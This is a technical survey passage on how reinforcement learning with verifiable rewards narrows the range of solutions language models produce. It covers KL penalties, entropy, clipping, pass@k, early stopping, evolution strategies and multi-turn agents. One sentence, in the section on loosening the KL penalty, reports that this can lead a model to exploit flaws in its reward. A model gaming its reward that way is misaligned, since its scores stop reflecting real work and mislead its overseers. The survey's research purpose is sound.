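A likely reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual outputs rather than strategies. If strategy A has ten correct wordings and strategy B has one, equal probability for every correct text means that A accounts for ten of every eleven successes. An entropy bonus over complete trajectories also favours strategies that can be written in many ways.

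### Why training may miss the target

In the experiment with the integers 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy would keep the reference model's odds between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model preferred, but the others settled on 2. The theory cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because the optimal policy would still give 1 the higher probability.

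One reason is that the KL penalty is weak compared with the feedback loop in ordinary gradient training. For the policy that starts with probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, training without a penalty raises the odds of A over B from 1.5 to 12.8 by the time accuracy reaches 99.9%. With a penalty of β = 0.001, the odds would eventually settle at 1.5, but when accuracy reaches 99.9%, the reward still pushes them up about three times as strongly as the penalty pulls them down. They would return to 1.5 only after much more training.

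The KL penalty is weak because dropping a rare strategy barely lowers the objective. If the reference model's successes are split 9 to 1 between two strategies, dropping the rarer one adds log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.01, this lowers the objective by only 0.001. Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. That is a good description of training runs of ordinary length, but if both strategies earn equal rewards, any positive β preserves the reference odds at the optimum.

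Training software can also compute the KL penalty incorrectly. GRPO adds a sampled estimate of the KL divergence directly to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that differentiating this estimate does not give the gradient of the intended penalty, because it ignores how the parameters affect which trajectories the model samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the penalty. The version with the correct gradient was stable and led to better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. GRPO's version was also stable, but two others became unstable or collapsed.

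Sampling noise also moves the policy away from the target. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor. Real updates use only a few samples. To isolate the effect of sampling noise, they study a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs, all with a reward of 1. The expected change in the parameters is zero, but expected entropy falls wherever entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the update.

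Huang and colleagues also gave every output a reward of −1 instead of +1. The proof implies that entropy still falls on average, through rare but large drops, even though the most common outputs now receive the most penalties. The experiment showed such drops. Their remedy, Conditional KL, penalises only changes in the distribution of correct answers, so the policy can move probability from wrong answers to right ones without a penalty. They report that it preserves diversity and restricts reward gains less than an ordinary KL penalty.

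### Forward and reverse KL

A KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL. It averages over the policy's samples, so strategies the policy no longer uses hardly affect it. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's samples, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability of using one of the reference model's strategies approaches zero. If the reference model splits its attempts 9 to 1 between two strategies and the policy uses the rarer one in only 0.1% of attempts, the reverse KL is about 0.10 and the forward KL about 0.37. If the policy never uses the rarer strategy, the reverse KL is still only 0.105, while the forward KL is infinite.

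GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under a forward KL penalty too:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference odds. For two equally likely strategies with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the odds become about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. That is still a narrow policy, but the weaker strategy would appear at least once in about a third of eight-attempt samples. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that the direction of the KL matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

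Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence as penalties in language model training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure that compares each of two distributions with their average. They first sampled eight answers to every training problem and put the problems that the model usually solved into a rehearsal set. On this set, training only kept the model close to stored correct answers from the reference model. On the remaining problems, the model trained for reward with no penalty.

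The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on writing database queries. Bird is the benchmark used for training, and Spider contains queries to other databases. "First answer" is the accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Bird, first answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, first answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
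| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon with rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Forward and reverse KL perform almost equally on Bird, but forward KL does better on Spider and on mathematics problems, which were not part of this training. The average mathematics score was 60.4 before training, 52.4 after GRPO, 48.5 with reverse KL and 61.0 with forward KL.

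These gains may owe as much to rehearsal as to the choice of divergence, because the new methods changed both. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every problem while also training on all of them for reward, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but first-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. Pass@16 can also rise without the model using more strategies per problem. In the forward KL runs, the penalty used one stored answer per problem, which helps preserve the model's ability to solve that problem but does little to directly protect alternative solutions. However, Li and colleagues report that a model trained with forward KL used several solution styles, while one trained with reverse KL used only one.

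Others have loosened or removed the penalty instead. *SAGE* (2026) reviews this work and reports that doing so can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable, lowers pass@1 or leads the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

### Entropy during training

A fall in entropy often accompanies improvement. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance R and token entropy H with

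R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants for each setting. Performance cannot exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. If entropy starts at 0.3 and ends at zero, for example, the formula predicts that a 73% fall in entropy brings 76% of the total gain.

The formula describes runs with no intervention to control entropy. It does not show that losing entropy causes the gain, or that a model with more entropy left has more room to improve. Token entropy can also fall because the model makes fewer mistakes.

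Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a second formula. If an update changes the logit of each possible next token v by Δz(v), the entropy changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(v), Δz(v) )

where the covariance is taken over tokens sampled from the policy. Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, or lowers those of unlikely ones. Yu and colleagues checked this approximation on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. It predicted the direction of change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

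The same formula shows why entropy is a poor measure of the balance between strategies. The policy in the earlier example uses A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.20, and fails half the time. Failure is the most likely outcome, and training lowers its logit, so the covariance is negative and entropy rises at first. Meanwhile, the odds of A over B also rise, so successes become less evenly divided between the two.

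Cui and colleagues propose two remedies that act on the small share of tokens with the largest covariance. Clip-Cov excludes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Looser clipping

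*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, prevents the fall in entropy by changing the clipping rule. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token at 90% would reach its limit at 108%, so the limit never restrains it. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the rare token can reach 1.28%. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because loosening it would make rare tokens easier to push towards zero. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning must move far from its starting point.

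The looser limit kept entropy higher. When the developers added their changes one at a time, this one raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 36% to 38%. The complete system reached 50%, compared with 30% for basic GRPO, so most of the improvement came from other changes. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

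*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the upper and lower clipping limits. Removing the upper limit raised entropy in mathematics training, while removing the lower limit reduced it. The choice of limits can therefore prevent entropy from collapsing even without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

It is less clear whether higher entropy helps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes some runs in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated without a trend, and others that made useful progress with low entropy.

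### More strategies or more wording?

Yu and colleagues compared entropy with a count of strategies. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using six methods: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which uses entropy to adjust the advantages) and GTPO (which limits the growth of entropy). They then measured strategy retention, the effective number of successful strategies as a percentage of its value before training. Accuracy and pass@64 are for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

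| Method | 3B: accuracy | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: retention | 7B: accuracy | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
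| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Every method lost some diversity, but no model came close to using a single strategy. GTPO reduced token entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training but retained about 84% of the effective number of strategies in the smaller model and 86% in the larger. Much of the entropy it removed must therefore have come from something other than variety among correct strategies. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies, below KL-Cov's, but retained slightly more strategies than KL-Cov. DAPO, despite its looser clipping limit, retained fewer strategies than GRPO at both sizes.

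Raising entropy therefore does not reliably preserve strategies, let alone add new ones. The additional entropy is not necessarily just varied wording, since some of it comes from failed attempts and Yu and colleagues did not measure variation within a strategy.

Retention was more closely related to success over many attempts. Among the trained 7B models with a reported pass@64, retention and pass@64 give the same ranking, and among the 3B models their rank correlation is 0.81. These correlations are based on five and six models, each trained once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The ranking by accuracy was different. DAPO had the highest accuracy of the 7B models but the second-lowest retention.

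The larger Clip-Cov model's answers later grew until they reached the length limit, the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and accuracy dropped almost to zero. The table shows its results from before this failure. Once nearly every attempt in a group fails, the rewards no longer differ and GRPO-style advantages vanish, so controlling the entropy of individual tokens does little to help the model recover.

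## What happens to the range of solutions when reasoning models are trained?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether RLVR enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared pass@k before and after training. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them as k grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mainly makes it easier to sample reasoning that the base model could already produce.

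A model can become more accurate on a single attempt and still do worse over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@k cannot exceed 50% because the second problem is never solved. The base model overtakes the trained one at the 14th attempt. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

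There were two main replies. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer and reported that it learned to solve problems beyond the base model's reach. Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and they also found new ability. Stricter scoring matters when a model gets many attempts at each problem, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

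Both sides argued about which problems a model can solve. Pass@k cannot measure how many ways the model can solve each one. Counting those ways requires a task with a complete list of solutions.

### Which solutions disappear in Countdown?

Countdown provides such a list. Zhou and Li sorted the valid solutions to each problem into entrance families, according to the first number and the first operator. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 belong to the family "4 ×". Other families begin with "5 −" or "9 −". The average problem has about 2.5 families. The chance of solving a problem through a given family is then a product:

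P(solve through family) = P(start in family) × P(finish correctly, given that start)

A solution can disappear because the model no longer tries it or because the model can no longer complete it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a model that has only stopped trying a solution may just need a hint to try it.

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, using one rollout per problem and no KL penalty. They tested it on 150 new problems with 320 attempts at each. All figures in the table are percentages.

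| Training step | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1 | 7.6 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 21.8 | 41.6 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| 75 | 12.9 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 28.3 |
| 150 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| 275 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Coverage more than tripled over the first 50 steps and then fell by two thirds, ending close to where it began. Pass@256 also rose and fell, but ended well above the base model's level. Whether this run narrowed the model therefore depends on which checkpoint the final model is compared with. Much of the early rise came from learning the answer format, so step 50 is the more informative baseline for measuring what training later removed.

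Pass@1 rose about 5.6-fold between steps 50 and 275. Zhou and Li report a more than fiftyfold increase over this period, but that figure fits the rise from step 25. Pass@1, pass@256 and coverage were all lower at step 275 than at step 150, although the drop in pass@1 is within sampling error.

Coverage fell even on problems the model could still solve. On the 58 problems it solved at both step 50 and step 275, pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7% while coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. The model solved another 33 problems only at step 50, and none only at step 275. Even with 2,048 attempts per problem, the final model solved none of the 33. But it gave no readable answer to any of them, so formatting failures may explain part of that loss.

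Zhou and Li repeated the analysis on a public series of GRPO checkpoints. This run started from an instruction-tuned model, and 90% of its answers were in the right format by step 25, so formatting matters much less here. From step 25 to step 450, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8% and pass@256 from 75.0% to 62.1%.

The timing of the decline is clearer on a separate set of 300 problems. By step 100, pass@1 had risen from 14.2% to 32.1%, and coverage had risen slightly, from 35.8% to 38.5%. Coverage then fell to 25.8% by step 450. Softmax policy gradient produces the same rise and fall in coverage when a rarer correct strategy first gains probability from failures and later loses it to a more common correct strategy.

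### Starting a solution and finishing it

To find where in a solution diversity was lost, Zhou and Li took 1,530 correct solutions written by a solver and measured the probability that the PPO model gave to each at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the natural logarithm of the probability fell by 4.50 per token up to the first operator and by 0.28 per token after it. An average token therefore became about 90 times less likely in the opening and 1.3 times less likely later.

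These per-token figures exaggerate the contrast, because the opening is only a few tokens long. The total fall was 8.5 over the opening and 3.1, about a quarter of the combined fall, over the rest. Part of the fall may also reflect differences in phrasing between the solver and the trained model, rather than the choice of solution.

In a second test, Zhou and Li supplied the opening directly by ending the prompt with text such as "Let me try: 4 *" for the model to continue. At step 275, this raised the share of attempts that reached a correct solution in the chosen family from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some increase is automatic, because every attempt then starts in that family. But the same openings led to a correct solution only 11.3% of the time at step 50, so training had made the model better at completing these solutions, even though by step 275 it seldom started them on its own.

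The model still had only modest success at finishing a solution from its opening. Once the opening is fixed, a random continuation reaches the target about 7% of the time. On problems with four numbers, which leave more arithmetic to do, the model succeeded 4.9% of the time, against 1.3% by chance.

How well a lost family can be recovered also depends on how common it used to be. Zhou and Li found 28 families that the model started at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, the final model completed these 52.9% of the time, slightly more than at step 50. In a broader sample of 276 families that the final model never started, it completed them only 8.7% of the time.

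Zhou and Li also tried to restore the lost solutions without supplying openings. They averaged the weights of layers 20 to 28 in the final model with those from step 50. On 100 problems with 64 attempts each, this raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% (a relative gain of 37%) with no loss of pass@1. Asking the model for a different method raised coverage only to 12.5%, and raising the temperature only to 12.7%. Taking half the attempts from each checkpoint raised it to 21.1%, but pass@1 fell from 27.8% to 16.1%. Zhou and Li attribute the gain from weight averaging to reopened entrances. Coverage alone cannot confirm this, because the averaged layers affect every token the model writes.

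The range of solutions narrows similarly on ordinary mathematics problems, although nobody can list all their solutions. Zhou and Li compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the average number of distinct first calculations fell from 9.0 to 2.2. On a problem about how many cookies Henry baked last year, the base model worked backwards from this year's total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, and it used the same algebraic equation in 53 of them.

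The trained model could still solve problems from many of the first steps it had stopped using. When Zhou and Li supplied a first calculation that the base model often used and the trained model did not, the trained model reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500.

### Can a model gain accuracy without losing as much variety?

If training improves some decisions and needlessly narrows others, it should be possible to keep the improvements without the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues tested this by combining a base model with its GRPO-trained version during generation. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

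In Zhang and colleagues' main run on the AIME problems, pass@1 was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the combination, which therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain. They also counted how many of 16 responses to the same problem had different first 300 characters. The average was 15.6 for the base model, 3.2 for the trained model and 9.7 for the combination.

Those counts mostly measure wording. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", which doesn't indicate its method. Success over many attempts is better evidence of the range of solutions. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, a difference of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The combination's lead over the base model was similar, but its confidence interval just includes zero.

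Mixing the two models' responses did not have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues took 92% of the complete responses from the trained model and 8% from the base model, pass@1 matched the combination's, but pass@256 was only 61.5%. The comparison favours the combination in one respect, because running both models for every token uses more compute.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the trained model's accuracy gain, and using the trained model's later tokens recovered another 56%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not improve the base model and sometimes made it worse. The trained model therefore contributes the choice of token at particular points, and the base model can continue from these tokens without reproducing all of the trained model's behaviour.

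### Does training continue for too long?

Narrowing late in training suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop earlier or to stop practising solved problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the formula for pass@k. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

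d/dp [ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

Pass@256 rises with p at a rate of 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is 12.5%. One success in a group of eight rollouts suggests a p of about 12.5%, where pass@256 is already almost 1. A single success could be lucky, so Yuan and colleagues also average the rate over all possible values of p, treating them as equally likely before seeing the rollouts. The expected rate is then 8.73 for a problem with no success in eight rollouts and 0.27 for a problem with one.

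Further practice on solved problems can therefore barely raise pass@256 on those problems. The formula does not explain why pass@256 falls on other problems. A model that always solves a problem in the same way still has a pass@256 of 1 on it, so narrowing lowers the score only if habits that work on practised problems spread through shared parameters to problems where they fail.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks hardly changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

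Yuan and colleagues then restricted updates to problems on which all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, which would leave no training signal when every rollout fails, so they gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. Every update then made a sampled wrong answer less likely. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks, whereas training on problems with more successes generally lowered it.

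This intervention changed both the choice of problems and the training signal. Training only on unsolved problems meant only penalising failures, while training only on problems with eight successes meant only reinforcing correct answers. The result supports a change of method, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the choice of problems and how much from the absence of reinforcement.

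Early stopping requires neither change, but Yuan and colleagues tested it with a training method that already gives successes less weight. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4%, close to the base model's 78.5%. It lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%, still well above the base model's 28.5%.

Yuan and colleagues also use their results to answer Yue and colleagues. They followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that ordinary RLVR made some of them solvable, mostly early in training. The total number of solvable problems still fell, because the model later became unable to solve a larger number of others. Pass@256 can therefore decline even when the model gains the ability to solve some new problems. Some of these apparent gains may be due to chance, since a base model that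 solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

### Does narrowing cause sudden collapse?

Some runs fail abruptly instead of narrowing gradually. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five common methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Accuracy rose for a while and then dropped sharply. They argue that the models could not keep solving problems because they had lost too many strategies.

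They define a strategy by how trajectories respond to training. Two trajectories belong to the same strategy if making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates on other trajectories affect both in nearly the same way. They then prove two theorems. The first shows that while accuracy stays strictly between 0% and 100%, training soon puts nearly all of a problem's probability on one strategy. The second sets a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy, so accuracy must fall if training pushes the number below that minimum.

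The first theorem's proof predicts concentration in roughly 1/(ηL²) steps, where η is the learning rate and L is the number of tokens in a response. With the common learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and responses of 1,000 tokens, that is about one step, ignoring constants that the proof does not specify. Actual runs concentrate far more slowly. After 450 steps of GRPO, the Countdown model still spread its correct answers over the equivalent of about two entrance families per problem. The mathematics models that Yu and colleagues trained kept at least 84% of their effective number of strategies. Neither study groups trajectories exactly as Huang and colleagues do, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

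The L² comes from assuming that the gradient of a trajectory's log-probability grows in proportion to its length. Huang and colleagues support this by showing that the size of the gradient divided by L is positive, which is true of any nonzero gradient. For text that the policy samples itself, each token's gradient averages to zero given the text before it, so the contributions of different tokens are uncorrelated and the typical size of their sum grows only as the square root of L. The estimate then becomes 1/(ηL), or about 1,000 steps, and the proof fails because it needs concentration to happen in far fewer than L steps.

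Two further assumptions make concentration look faster and more certain than it is. The proof treats each strategy's advantage as fixed during concentration, although advantages shrink as accuracy rises. It also assumes that no two strategies tie exactly, but two strategies that always succeed do tie when the verifier returns only 1 or 0.

The second theorem has a different weakness. For N test problems, the minimum is proportional to

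m · N^(P − γ)

where m is the smallest number of strategies available for any problem before training and P is the accuracy. The term γ is the share of problems for which some trajectory gives an answer that would be correct for a different problem. With N = 500, m = 4, P = 0.7 and γ close to zero, the expression is about 310. A model with one strategy for each problem would have 500, if strategies for different problems count separately. Since the constant of proportionality is unknown, the theorem does not establish that one strategy per problem is too few.

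Other models remain accurate with very little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly but rarely varied its colouring, and the path-planning model of Wang and colleagues kept perfect accuracy on its training pairs while producing only one path for each. Huang and colleagues exempt GPQA, a science test with four options per question, because its problems share the same few answers.

The sudden drops in accuracy are still unexplained and may have more than one cause. For example, Yu and colleagues' larger Clip-Cov run failed when its responses grew to the length limit.

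A training experiment by Huang and colleagues offers better evidence for protecting strategies. For each problem, another language model wrote four hints, each naming a different method, and a penalty kept Qwen3-4B from learning one of these methods much faster than the others. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% when trained with GRPO, and its accuracy did not collapse. Adding the hints to GRPO without the penalty left accuracy at 43.3%, so the hints alone do not explain the gain. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about four problems.

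### When does breadth survive?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Zhou and Li applied it to the model the GRPO run started from, using Countdown solutions written by a solver. The table compares the results, as percentages, on the same 135 problems, with 320 attempts at each.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
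| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |
| Supervised, 1 solution per problem | 12.0 | 85.6 | 47.1 |
| Supervised, up to 4 solutions per problem | 33.3 | 91.6 | 70.9 |
| Supervised, up to 8 solutions per problem | 29.3 | 90.3 | 76.6 |

Supervised models trained on several solutions per problem had far higher coverage than the final GRPO model but were less accurate. The supervised model trained on one solution per problem had almost the same accuracy and coverage as GRPO at step 25. The number of different solutions per problem therefore seems to matter more than supervised training itself, but few real tasks have a solver that can supply several.

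Zhou and Li then applied GRPO to the model that had learned from up to four solutions. After 500 steps, its entropy had fallen very low. They do not report its coverage, so the number of solutions it lost is unknown, but first learning from multiple solutions evidently did not stop the policy from concentrating.

OLMo 3, an openly documented model family, is a more hopeful example. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR. Zhou and Li tested the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage on six mathematics benchmarks. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of RLVR, pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%. The entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14. In Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model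 reduced this entropy from 1.06 to 0.74.

The two models differ in data and training methods as well as the order of the stages, so this comparison does not show what preserved OLMo 3's variety. The Countdown experiment shows that supervised training beforehand is not enough on its own to preserve variety.

A different way of searching for reward may also narrow a model less. Evolution strategies create many copies of a model, add random noise to the parameters of each, and score the copies on the task. The update moves the original towards the noise that scored well:

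θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢεᵢ

Here θ stands for the parameters, α is the step size, N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, and zᵢ is that copy's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The update does not require assigning credit to individual tokens.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO using the same amount of computation. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks. They trained a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on harder mathematics and tested it on four mathematics tasks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 in percent.

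| Model | Base: pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@32 | Evolution strategies: pass@1 / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

In all four models, evolution strategies gave higher pass@32 than GRPO but lower pass@1. In Qwen2.5-7B, evolution strategies left average pass@1 slightly below the base model's. Two of the six tasks used for the first three models are multiple-choice tests, on which a model given 32 attempts can score well just by varying its guesses. When those two tasks are excluded, evolution strategies still lead GRPO on pass@32 by about one to three points.

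Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety among the copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 20% of the time and another never does. One attempt from each will solve the problem 20% of the time, while two attempts from a single model with the same average success rate of 10% will solve it 19% of the time. The group of copies has this benefit, but they prove that the updated model keeps it only under further conditions.

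Evolution strategies also raised accuracy less than GRPO did, so they may preserve variety partly because they change the model's behaviour less. Comparing them with a GRPO run stopped at the same pass@1 would test this. The comparison is especially relevant because Yuan and colleagues found that shorter training preserves success over many attempts. Ba and colleagues tried running one method after the other, with half the updates for each. On the distilled model, evolution strategies followed by GRPO gave a pass@1 of 52.3%, close to GRPO's, and a pass@32 of 79.2%, slightly above that of either method alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same order lowered pass@32 to 76.5%, below both the base model and GRPO alone.

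## Do agents that act over many turns narrow in the same way?

A mathematics problem stays the same while a model works on it, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

P(trajectory) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history (the task and all earlier actions and observations), aₜ is the next action and oₜ₊₁ is the observation that follows.

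A small narrowing at each step compounds over many turns, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with each choice. An agent that faces five two-way choices and splits evenly at each has 32 equally likely sequences. If it takes one option 90% of the time at each choice, the effective number of sequences falls to 5.1, and at 99% it falls to 1.3.

Early choices matter most because they determine which situations the agent meets later, and the agent cannot undo some of them, such as a wrong push in Sokoban. An agent that stops checking the toilet for the spray bottle also stops collecting experience of what to do there.

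Some tasks require steps to be done in order. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so making many attempts with one search each cannot replace making one attempt with two searches.

Errors also accumulate over many steps. An agent that acts correctly 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 36% of attempts, and raising its accuracy to 98% increases this to 67%. An agent can also improve by recovering from mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO in identical situations from a multi-turn programming task and FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid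 of ice without falling into a hole. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

Recovery takes extra turns, and the trained agents' advantage shrank or disappeared when they had few turns. Accurate scores for individual steps reduced this weakness in FrozenLake, but most real tasks have no such scores.

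### Do agents lose tasks they could once solve?

In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban and FrozenLake. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Game | Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None | 20.7 | 76.6 |
| Sokoban | PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| Sokoban | GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| FrozenLake | None | 26.3 | 89.1 |
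| FrozenLake | PPO | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| FrozenLake | GRPO | 63.4 | 77.8 |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. Oh and colleagues also compared 14 publicly available base models with their fully trained versions and usually found the same trade-off. On WebShop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the trained version solved 56%. These comparisons isolate the effect of reinforcement learning less well, because the base models had a more forgiving interface for calling tools and the trained versions had also received other training.

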